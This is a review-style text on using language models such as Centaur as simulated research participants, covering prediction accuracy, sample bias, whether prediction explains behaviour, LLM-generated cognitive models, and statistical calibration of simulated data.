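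Chiron's results also suggest that predictions are more accurate when the test data are close to the training data. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted that person's other answers with an average accuracy of 0.522 on the 25 kinds of data in its prediction training, compared with 0.425 for the best other model. On four questionnaires left out of that training, Chiron's accuracy was 0.391, compared with 0.370 for the best other model. Three of the four were still used to train Chiron to measure traits, so they were not entirely new to it.

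### Following the same people across tasks

To predict what a person will do in a new task, a model has to learn how behaviour in one task relates to behaviour in another. It can't learn this directly from Psych-101, because the dataset doesn't link anyone's records across experiments.

As with trust and buying, measuring two behaviours in separate groups doesn't show how they are related. Suppose 60% of one group are cautious with lotteries, and 60% of another group keep choosing a familiar slot machine. If both groups represent the same population, between 20% and 60% of people could do both. More participants would make both percentages more precise, but would not narrow that range unless some people did both tasks.

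Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, therefore recruited 601 people in the United States and gave each of them tasks from two of four types: slot machines, trade-offs such as risk against reward, learning and judging categories, and social decisions. Most people completed six tasks. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Psych-101, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another.

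The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, predicted new participants better than the version trained only on Psych-101. Part of that gain must come from familiarity with the 12 tasks, so Asano and colleagues isolated the contribution of personal information by replacing the person's record in the earlier task with somebody else's. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for different pairs of tasks.

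| Task to predict | Related earlier task: own record | Related earlier task: someone else's | Unrelated earlier task: own record | Unrelated earlier task: someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| Trade-offs | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Social decisions | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.120 | 1.125 |

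A person's own record clearly helped the model when it came from an earlier task of the same kind, most of all for trade-offs. When the record came from another category of task, the gain was at most 0.005. For slot machines, the model did slightly better with no earlier record (0.745) than with the person's own record from an unrelated task.

Asano and colleagues conclude that Cross-Centaur uses personal tendencies that carry over between categories. The table supports this for related tasks but gives little evidence of it for unrelated ones. People's choices in social games may do little to predict how they play slot machines, or a few hundred participants may be too few to learn a weak relation.

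The averages may also hide some benefit at the start of a task. When Cross-Centaur predicts a person's tenth choice, it already has the previous nine, so a record from another task adds less. Reporting results for the first choice separately would show how well the model predicts the behaviour of someone it has not yet observed in that task. Researchers who want to simulate a whole session would need this information, because they would have no real choices with which to correct the model along the way.

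Cross-Centaur also understates how much people differ. In one slot-machine task, its predictions ranked participants well by how much reward they missed (r = 0.84), but the predictions varied less from person to person than the participants' actual results did.

### How the sample shapes the fit

Training reduces the average loss over everyone in the data, so the largest groups have the most influence. Suppose 90% of the participants come from rich Western countries, where 70% take the sure option, and 10% come from elsewhere, where 40% do. If the prompt doesn't include where each participant is from, the model minimizes its loss by giving the sure option a probability of 0.67 for everyone.

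| Group | Score with the shared probability | Best possible score for the group |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% from rich Western countries | 0.613 | 0.611 |
| The 10% from elsewhere | 0.825 | 0.673 |
| Everyone together | 0.634 | 0.617 |

For the smaller group, the shared probability is worse than a coin flip, which would score 0.693. The average score for everyone is only 0.017 above the best possible, so it hardly shows this problem, and neither would a held-out test with the same mix of people.

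Stating a person's country in the prompt can in principle solve the problem, but only if the training data include enough people from that country for the model to learn how they choose. Psych-201's cross-cultural studies make such training possible. Huang and colleagues' benchmark draws on game data from more than 50 countries and personality tests from 158. But Cross-Centaur's training data on linked tasks come only from US residents fluent in English.

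Some studies have found that accuracy differs between groups even within one country. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education or moderate political views. In Wang and colleagues' robbery experiment, the simulated beliefs matched those of White participants best, even when the fine-tuning data was balanced across ethnic groups as far as possible.

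Some of these differences may have causes other than biased training data. A twin that answers near the middle of every scale will be more accurate for people with moderate views. Small groups can also look badly matched by chance, because the answers of 30 people differ more from any smooth distribution than the answers of 600. Researchers can check for this by comparing groups of equal size, or by measuring how much two random halves of the same group differ.

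Balanced sampling gives a group more weight in the loss by repeating the same few people's answers, but it adds no information about how that group's members differ from one another. To learn that, researchers need to recruit more people from the group, and preferably have each person choose more than once and complete more than one task.

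## Whether accurate prediction explains human behaviour

A model could predict individuals, groups and whole sessions accurately without explaining why people choose as they do. Many mechanisms can produce the same choices, so matching the choices doesn't show which mechanism people use.

For example, in one of the tasks in Centaur's training data, participants choose between two products after learning which ones four experts recommend. Each expert can recommend one product, both or neither, and the experts' reliability ranges from 60% to 90%. One participant may count the recommendations and choose the product with more, a strategy psychologists call equal weighting. Another may start with the most reliable expert, work down the list, and follow the first one who recommends only one of the products, a strategy called take-the-best.

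Of the 120 possible pairs of products with different recommendations, both strategies lead to the same choice in 84, the count is tied in 27, and the strategies lead to opposite choices in only nine. If an experiment used only the 84 pairs where the strategies agree, it could not show which strategy participants followed, however many people took part. A neural network could also memorise the 84 answers and predict everyone perfectly without using either strategy.

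A model as flexible as Centaur may predict behaviour accurately without explaining it. Xie and Zhu found that it could predict choices better than cognitive models even when the prompt left out the task. Participants had to see the task to respond, so they can't have made their choices that way.

### What a good fit leaves open

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur did not face severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if it did not work like a person. Predicting choices on the 84 pairs would not be a severe test, because almost any sensible strategy would pass. They add that even if Centaur behaved like a person under unusual manipulations, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned, since the model comes with no theory.

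A theory also rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that Centaur could reproduce such a pattern as easily as a real one if given data that showed it. They also ask what psychologists would have concluded if Centaur had predicted no better than chance. The fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's architecture or any of its 70 billion weights, none of which is a claim about the mind.

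This argument is more convincing about the training method than about the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and some are wrong. For example, it adapts only weakly when two slot machines swap payoffs. But that failure doesn't count against any particular theory of learning, because Centaur isn't based on one.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, question whether Centaur does 160 different tasks. They imagine a demon that can describe exactly what any agent does in an experiment, including the procedure it follows. The demon would describe Centaur the same way every time, as receiving the beginning of a story about a participant and producing the next token. It would therefore judge the two experiments in each of the 12,720 possible pairs to be identical. On this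 view, Centaur is more like someone reading about an experiment than a participant in it.

The comparison with a reader helps to explain why Centaur can repeat 256 digits, but the argument depends on how one describes the task. One could equally say that a brain only turns signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, yet it clearly does many different things in doing so. Continuing a story about lotteries may also require different computations from continuing one about memory. The demon's verdict shows that a wide range of experiments is not evidence of a wide range of mechanisms, but it doesn't show which computations the model performs.

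#### When the model also gives reasons

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. A good fit is evidence only of prediction. Adding a convincing reason doesn't establish what produced the choice, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Researchers have shown this by secretly switching the outcome of a choice and asking participants to explain it.

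Wang suggests asking whether a weaker system would pass the same test, such as an accurate predictor combined with a separate program that sees each prediction and writes a plausible reason for it. Wang applies this question to work like that of Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model to reason about gambles before predicting what people would choose. If loss aversion appears in the model's reasoning, it is a hypothesis worth testing. To show that loss aversion drives people's choices, researchers could present the same outcomes as gains or as losses, or use gambles for which loss aversion and general caution predict different choices. Any conclusion would apply only to the task and population studied.

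#### Scoring the mechanism separately

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) warns against the "ascription fallacy", attributing human mechanisms to a system because its output looks human. The paper's framework, LAPITHS, therefore scores structure separately from performance. For the two-step task, where people choose a spaceship and then an alien, the paper lists four features of human learning.

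| Feature | Weight | Does Centaur have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its estimates after each outcome | 1/3 | No |
| Plans using the chances of reaching each planet | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps information available until the outcome | 1/6 | Yes |
| Has a limited memory | 1/6 | No |

Centaur's structure score is therefore 0.17. It also scores 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total, which gives

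0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Varying the weights by 30% moves the total between 0.32 and 0.51.

The zeros for updating and planning are less certain than the table suggests. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur a zero for updating because its weights stay fixed during a session, and a zero for planning because its architecture has no explicit planning component. But a network with fixed weights can still change its estimates through its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each new outcome. Its activations could also represent the chances of reaching each planet. Finding out whether Centaur does either would require looking inside the network.

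They also report that five general-purpose models came close to Centaur on this task without any fine-tuning, with average negative log-likelihoods of 0.54 to 0.58 against 0.51 (lower is better). This comparison is weak because the models had information about which aliens would pay out on the current trial, and participants did not. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing.

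### Does Centaur resemble the brain?

Binz and colleagues also offer some evidence from brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that were not in Centaur's training data. They recorded Centaur's activations before each choice and after each piece of feedback, and compressed them into a smaller set of numbers. They then fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region to predict brain activity from these numbers, using two blocks of the experiment for fitting and a third block for testing.

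Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer tested, and much better than the variables of a cognitive model did. The highest average correlation was about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the variation in activity.

The second dataset came from five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. When Binz and colleagues pooled the layers, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. They mainly wanted to check that training on experiments had not damaged the model's match with the brain in an unrelated setting. The result supports that, but it is very little evidence of an improvement.

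The two-step result is larger, but it may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. Centaur predicted activity most accurately in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hand. A model that predicts which key someone will press has information about the movement that follows, even if it arrives at the prediction in a completely different way from the person.

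The same applies to rewards. If a brain region becomes more active after every win, any network whose activations still encode the words "you find treasure" can predict this activity, because the regression will use that information. The network doesn't have to learn from the treasure, or even use it in its own predictions. A fairer test would first predict brain activity from the choices, the rewards and Centaur's final probabilities, then check whether adding Centaur's internal activations improves the prediction.

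Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such correlations are easy to obtain. They asked general-purpose models to write down activity values for 14 brain regions, and these values correlated with the human ones at up to 0.93. However, the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, which the models may have reproduced. The correlation also measured whether the right regions were more active than others, whereas Binz and colleagues measured changes in each region over time. The two figures are therefore not comparable, as Da Pelo and colleagues accept.

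Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, say the central challenge for such models in brain science is to link their computations to the mechanisms behind neural activity and cognition. A regression from one to the other doesn't provide that link.

### Using an opaque model to improve a theory

The best reply to the critics is that Centaur can help researchers find an explanation even if it isn't one itself. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this on the product-choice task with scientific regret minimisation, a method that uses an accurate but opaque model to find the predictable behaviour that a readable theory misses.

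1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the recommendations and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert.
2. They wrote this rule as a formula and fitted it to each participant. It did better than the three strategies in the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).
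3. For every choice, they subtracted the log-probability under the rule from Centaur's, then inspected the ten choices with the largest differences.
4. In all ten, the participant had taken the product with fewer recommendations but the support of a more reliable expert.
5. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best, which brought the AIC down to 71.7.

The comparison in the third step separates gaps in the theory from random mistakes. Suppose a participant presses the wrong key by accident, a choice to which the rule gives a probability of 0.02 and Centaur 0.03. The difference in log-probability is only 0.4, so the researchers can ignore it. If the rule gives a choice 0.1 and Centaur gives it 0.9, the difference is 2.2, and the theory probably has a gap. A list of only the rule's worst predictions would mix the two cases.

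In the revised model, each product's score is the sum of the weights of the experts who recommend it. From the best expert to the worst, the weights are

1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ, 1 − 0.875σ

where σ is fitted to each person. With σ at 0 the person only counts, and with σ at 1 the person follows take-the-best. Suppose experts 1 and 4 recommend product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 recommend product B. A's score minus B's is 1.25σ − 1, so people with σ above 0.8 prefer A. The original rule predicted B for everyone, although one of the participants in this situation chose A.

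The researchers used Centaur to find where to look, but they had to recognise the pattern and think of the weighted average themselves. The evidence for the new theory is also limited. It comes from ten people at most, because the experiment had fewer than 100 participants and Binz and colleagues used only the tenth they had kept out of training. They also seem to have scored the theory on the same people whose choices they had used to develop it.

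### Language models that write theories as code

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) automate more of this work. Their system, GeCCo, gives a language model a description of the task, some participants' data and a template for the code. The language model writes three cognitive models as short Python programs. GeCCo fits them to a second group of participants, shows the language model the best one and prompts it for three more. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best cognitive model on a third group.

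On the product-choice task, GeCCo's best program had an average BIC of 39.40, against 51.97 for the best model from the original study. BIC is similar to AIC, but its penalty for each parameter is ln n, where n is the number of choices, which comes to 4.6 points with 100 choices per person. The older model fits a separate weight for each expert, while GeCCo's program generates all the weights from one number, so the penalty alone could account for most or all of the difference. The gap was also nearly the same for every participant, as a fixed penalty would produce. GeCCo seems to have found a simpler theory here rather than a more accurate one. A simpler theory is still useful. Rmus and colleagues also report that, across their tasks, such programs captured as much of the explainable variation as Centaur.

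GeCCo's program multiplies each expert's reliability by a discount that grows as one goes down the list. This sounds quite different from a blend of two rules of thumb, but the weights can be almost the same:

| Expert | Blend of counting and take-the-best (σ = 0.9) | GeCCo's discount (0.65 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With these settings, both theories favour the same product in all 120 pairs. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. But their revised model also adds up weighted ratings, so they have ruled out only one particular set of weights. Even two theories that anyone can read may fit equally well while describing different thought processes.

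#### When readable code hides a mistake

Readable programs can also fit well for bad reasons. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and only three runs per task ended with a valid model. Some of the invalid programs used the participant's response to predict that same response. Others calculated the fit incorrectly, for instance with probabilities that didn't add up to 1.

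The DisCo system rejects programs that use the current response or later events, and periodically removes redundant parameters. On the two-step task, when the search started from a model-free learner, switching off both safeguards lowered the average BIC from 221 to 158 (lower is better). The results varied a lot between runs, but a researcher who looked only at the fit would have preferred the version without safeguards. When the search started from a model that also plans, switching them off hardly changed the average, which went from 221 to 225.

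DisCo also produced a theory that an experiment could test directly against an existing one. In a learning task where the best of three options keeps changing, the usual account is that people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. DisCo's program instead has a single learning speed, and the values of unchosen options gradually fade. It predicts that the longer an option has gone unchosen, the more slowly people will return to it once it becomes the best.

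Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used language models to evolve programs that model how three species, including humans, behave on a reward-learning task. The programs outperformed the best existing models for each species.

### Theories developed on simulated choices

If a language model can write theories and Centaur can supply the choices, researchers could search for theories without recruiting participants. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, using a version of the product task in which experts give graded ratings. They started with two theories, take-the-best and counting. In each of 25 cycles, language-model agents designed experiments to distinguish between the two current theories, collected choices from 25 simulated participants per experiment,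 and rewrote the theory that did worse.

They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing a product, and its square root shows how far off a typical prediction was, in percentage points.

| Theory | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.161 | 40 points |
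| Take-the-best | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Second theory developed on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Best theory developed on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Two theories developed on people | 0.018 | 13 points |

In the best theory developed on Centaur, people go through the experts in order of reliability and stop if one difference stands out enough. If none does, they weigh all the ratings together. This theory did almost as well as the theories developed on people, even though those were developed on the same ten experiments used for this test.

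Jagadish and colleagues argue that the simulator only needs to be accurate enough to identify the better theory. Suppose 70% of people choose a product but only 60% of Centaur's simulated participants do. If one theory predicts 75% and the other 30%, the simulated result is still closer to the better theory's prediction. If the second theory instead predicts 62%, the simulated result is closer to the worse theory's prediction. They therefore recommend switching to real participants once the theories make similar predictions, or once the experiments move far from Centaur's training data. Their task suited Centaur well because it was close to one in the training data and each choice was independent of the others.

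The two starting theories were easy to beat, since neither accounts for the size of a difference in ratings. It is also unclear how much Centaur contributed, because the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training text probably included much of the research on the psychology of such choices. Running the same search with choices from plain Llama or from a simple artificial rule would show how much the result depends on training a model on human data.

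### What would be evidence of a shared mechanism

Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is stronger evidence for an explanation than predicting more choices of the same kind. Suppose the best expert recommends only product A. If the other experts' recommendations change, someone who uses take-the-best should still choose A, while someone who adds up weighted ratings may switch to B. Researchers could also have participants click on each expert to reveal the recommendation, which would show whether people stop looking after the first useful one. Wang lists eye movements, response times and information search among the measures that can test claims about a mechanism, provided they suit that mechanism.

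Shared errors can be informative too, especially unusual ones. Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones. If a model picks wrong answers at random, it will pick the same one as a given person a quarter of the time when both are wrong. If they match much more often than that, they may be making mistakes for the same reason. The test needs questions of a kind the model was not trained on, because a model trained on people's answers can learn their usual mistakes without sharing the cause.

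The most direct evidence would come from comparing internal steps. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, for example, moves its estimate of a slot machine's value part of the way towards each new reward. Suppose researchers find a pattern in Centaur's activations that seems to represent this estimate. If Centaur follows the rule with a learning rate of 0.5, a win worth 1 should raise an estimate of 0.5 by 0.25. If the researchers set the estimate to 0.9 just before the win, it should rise by only 0.05. A network that merely stores recent wins would not respond this way, even if its ordinary predictions were just as good.

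Binz and colleagues suggest studying Centaur's internal representations to generate hypotheses about people, which later experiments could check. Those experiments are essential because finding the learning rule inside Centaur would only explain how Centaur makes its predictions. To test whether people learn the same way, researchers could raise a participant's expectations of a machine with a run of wins, then check whether one more win changes the next choice less than it would have without the run.

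## Using simulated participants as evidence

Jagadish and colleagues used Centaur's simulated choices to guide their search for a theory, then tested the final theories on real people. A poor simulation could have wasted their time, but the human experiments would have shown if a theory fitted only Centaur. This is exploratory use, in which a simulation helps researchers decide what to study. In confirmatory use, a conclusion about people depends on an estimate or test from the simulation.

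Researchers can use the same simulated result to explore or to support a claim about people. Suppose 62% of simulated participants choose 3 points for sure over an 80% chance of 4. A researcher who uses this figure to plan the size of a study is exploring. If she instead reports that about 62% of people prefer the sure points, she needs evidence that the figure holds for people.

### Screening ideas before recruiting anyone

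*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes several low-risk exploratory uses. Researchers can try out an analysis on simulated data, look for flaws in a questionnaire, or choose which published findings to replicate first. None of these uses requires the simulated averages to be exactly right. A trial run may still miss problems, because a model can follow instructions that would confuse people.

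Picking out true hypotheses is harder, since most new ideas are wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues had language models repeat 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, up to 81% of the main effects reappeared, but up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people became significant. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, 10 of them right, and her simulation has both of these rates. It will support about 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones. About 10% of the supported ideas are right, which is no better than picking ideas at random.

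Ranking several versions of an intervention requires less accuracy from a simulation than estimating each effect. In another study that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. A researcher might reasonably drop an intervention that ranks last of ten, but she shouldn't trust the order of two with similar simulated effects. If labs published their simulated rankings next to the human results, others could see how coarse such rankings are.

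### Interchangeable participants or corrected estimates

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify treating simulations as evidence about people. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in some studies, then treat simulated participants as interchangeable with real ones in related studies. Fine-tuning and better prompts can improve this agreement without changing the form of the argument. In statistical calibration, researchers instead collect some human answers alongside the simulated ones, measure how they differ, and correct the final estimate.

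Heuristic validation needs two assumptions, which Hullman and colleagues take from econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues. The first is that the model did not train on any of the experiments the researcher wants to generalise to, including those she uses to check it. Otherwise the model may match human results because it memorised them, and fail to match them on a new problem. The second is that the model's errors don't change the quantity of interest, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

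Suppose a message raises the share of people who take the guaranteed points from 58% to 62%, and a model predicts 56% without the message and 64% with it. The model is two percentage points off in each condition and right on average across the two, but it predicts an effect of eight percentage points, twice the actual four. The error in a predicted effect is the average error with the message minus the average error without it, which here is 2 − (−2) = 4 percentage points.

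Egami and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that Hullman and colleagues cite. Predicted labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors for a new effect, researchers would have to measure the effect in people, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

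Random sampling can get round the memory problem, but only for claims about accuracy. A researcher could list 1,000 lotteries, pick 50 at random, and give those to people. The model's average error on the 50 is then a fair estimate of its average error on all 1,000, even if it has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't extend to lotteries outside the list. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, likewise warns that success on some tasks is not enough evidence about related ones, and recommends calibration.

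Calibration works even if the model is biased, but only under certain conditions. The people who supply the human answers must come from the population being simulated, or researchers must be able to weight them to match it. The model must not have trained on those people's answers, and there must be enough people to estimate the model's error reliably.

### Prediction-powered inference with numbers

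The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose researchers want to know what share of a population takes the sure 3 points. They simulate 10,000 people and find a share of 0.62. They also recruit 200 real people from the same population and simulate each of them. The share is 0.55 among the 200 real people and 0.60 among their simulations.

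For the people they can check, the model's figure is 0.05 too high. They therefore subtract 0.05 from the large simulated sample:

0.62 + (0.55 − 0.60) = 0.57

The corrected estimate is slightly higher than the estimate of 0.55 from the 200 people alone. The model predicted a lower share for these 200 than for the 10,000, which suggests the human sample happened to include slightly too few cautious people.

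Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a more general version with a weight λ that sets how much the predictions count:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean in the large sample − simulated mean for the 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends mainly on the correlation between each person's real answer and the simulated answer for that person. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is also about 0.5, because real and simulated answers vary by similar amounts.

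| Method | Estimated share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated answers alone | 0.62 | 0.005, ignoring bias |
| 200 people alone | 0.55 | 0.035 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.035 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.031 |

The simulated answers look extremely precise, but their standard error covers only random variation, not the model's bias. At this correlation, the full correction is no more precise than the 200 people's answers alone, because it adds as much noise from the simulated answers as it removes from the human ones. Tuning the weight gives a modest improvement.

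The correction fails if researchers fine-tune the model on the same 200 people. A model that memorised their answers would predict their share of 0.55 exactly, so the measured error would be zero. The corrected estimate would then equal the model's prediction for everyone else, including any bias. Researchers can avoid this by training on half of the people and measuring the error on the other half, then swapping the halves.

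A correction also reproduces the faults of the human sample. If the 200 people are workers on an online platform who often guess, as Thomas and colleagues suspected some participants in choices13k did, the method moves the estimate towards the behaviour of people on that platform.

#### How many people the simulation saves

With an unlimited number of simulated answers and the best weight, n people give the precision of

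n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers.

| Correlation | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

With 10,000 simulated answers instead of an unlimited number, the figure for a correlation of 0.5 is 265. Simulating a million people would therefore add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that in large samples, when answers have only two possible values, no other unbiased method can extract more from the same predictions.

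The evidence suggests that the savings are usually small. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were given more than 500 answers from each person, reached an average correlation of 0.197. At that correlation, adding predictions to a sample of 200 people would make it about as precise as a sample of 208. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative observations. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. By the formula, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce that gain.

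Researchers lose information if they replace a fitted model's probabilities with simulated choices. Suppose a model correctly gives half of the people a 75% chance of taking the sure option and the other half a 25% chance. The correlation between these probabilities and the real choices is 0.5. Drawing one simulated choice per person lowers the correlation to 0.25, so 200 people give as much precision as 213 would without the model, instead of 267. For other kinds of answer, *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) extends the method to use the whole predicted distribution.

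In an experiment with two conditions, only the correlation within each condition matters. A model could correctly predict that a message raises the share of cautious choices by four percentage points and still not reduce the number of participants needed, if it could not tell which people within a condition were more cautious. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka study designs that use predictions as extra measurements inside a randomised experiment. They describe their software for the analysis in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

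### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Researchers without human data on their own question often cite a model's general record of simulating people instead. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench to make that record more specific. The benchmark rebuilds 12 published studies and scores 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. The paper tests ten models with four kinds of participant description, using 6,588 simulated participants for every combination of model and description.

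One score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each data set, the researchers calculate the probability of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect. They then multiply the matching probabilities and add them up. If the human data give 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the simulated data give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the score is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25

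GPT-5 Nano with detailed backstories had the best overall score, 0.589. Uncertainty in the human data also lowers the score, so this doesn't mean the model was wrong about the other 41%. In the example, even a simulation that matched the human probabilities exactly would score only 0.82.

The other score measures how closely the sizes of simulated and human effects agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the effects are unrelated. The best model reached only 0.292.

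Where the human studies found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects in the right direction were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones. In the classic framing problem, people switch from the safe option to the risky one when the wording changes from gains to losses, but the models often preferred the safe option under both wordings.

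Describing simulated participants in more detail did not reliably improve agreement. Liu and colleagues found that an instruction to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding backstories to demographic facts improved agreement on 15 and worsened it on 11. Researchers therefore can't assume that a description that worked for one effect will work for another.

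Several of the ten models are small and inexpensive, and none was trained on human choices as Centaur was, so a model with that training might do better. Looking up the results for the hypotheses closest to one's own question is more useful than relying on the average over all 45, which may hide failures on the ones that matter.

### Testing whether the wording produced the result

A simulation that matches people with one prompt may not match them with another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told every player to be strategic and maximise its payoff, but wrote this instruction as a paragraph, a list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph.

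The same choice of format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had much smaller effects, mostly below 10 points. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance which details matter, or assume that the results of a check on one model apply to another.

Ye and colleagues propose robustness audits that separate changes of representation, such as turning a paragraph into a list, from changes of design, such as altering who interacts with whom. A conclusion about people should hold under the first kind of change but may reasonably depend on the second. In their simulated social network of 100 users, connecting users to slightly more like-minded neighbours changed interaction from mostly mixed to mostly same-side. That result limits where a claim about echo chambers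 holds, but it isn't evidence that the simulation is unreliable.

To audit a claim, researchers state it, record in advance which changes they will make to the study and what would count as the same result, run the variants, and narrow the claim if necessary. More ambitious claims should get more checking. An exploratory result needs to hold for more than one prompt, random seed and model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on each part of the design that could produce it, and a policy recommendation needs the most checking.

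A stable simulation can still be wrong about people. DeepSeek's results don't change with format, but that doesn't show whether people would cooperate as often as it does. Some changes of wording affect how people behave, so a simulation that never responds to wording may be wrong because it is too stable.

### When matching a human effect proves little

Researchers usually test a simulated intervention by comparing its effect with the effect observed in humans. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that a model can pass this test without responding to the intervention at all.

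Researchers first choose a margin, such as 0.20 standard deviations. The simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies entirely within that margin. Now consider a "model" that always predicts no effect. It passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin

where b is the human effect and SE is its standard error. If the human effect is 0.05 and its standard error 0.06, the left side is 0.149, so a prediction of no effect passes at 0.20. Anyone can work this out from the published human result before running a simulation.

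Shao and colleagues applied the check to an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had assembled in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. GPT-4's predictions passed on 58 of 156 comparisons. A baseline that always predicts no effect passed on 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed.

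The archive contains good evidence that GPT-4 could predict effects, but the 58 passes are a poor measure of that ability. Its predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human results. It also passed on 16 comparisons where predicting no effect failed, while a simulation with the same amount of noise but no response to the treatments would average only 1.58 such passes. Its main fault was exaggerating the effects, and when Shao and colleagues shrank its predictions by a factor they had estimated on the other experiments, the number of passes rose from 58 to 76.

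They also ran a new test with Claude Sonnet 5.5, using two experiments on attitudes to climate change. One had 4,003 American participants, and those in the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The model simulated each respondent with and without this message.

| Outcome | Effect in people | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak out in public | 0.007 | 0.028 |
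| Beliefs about what others think and do | 0.351 | 0.065 |

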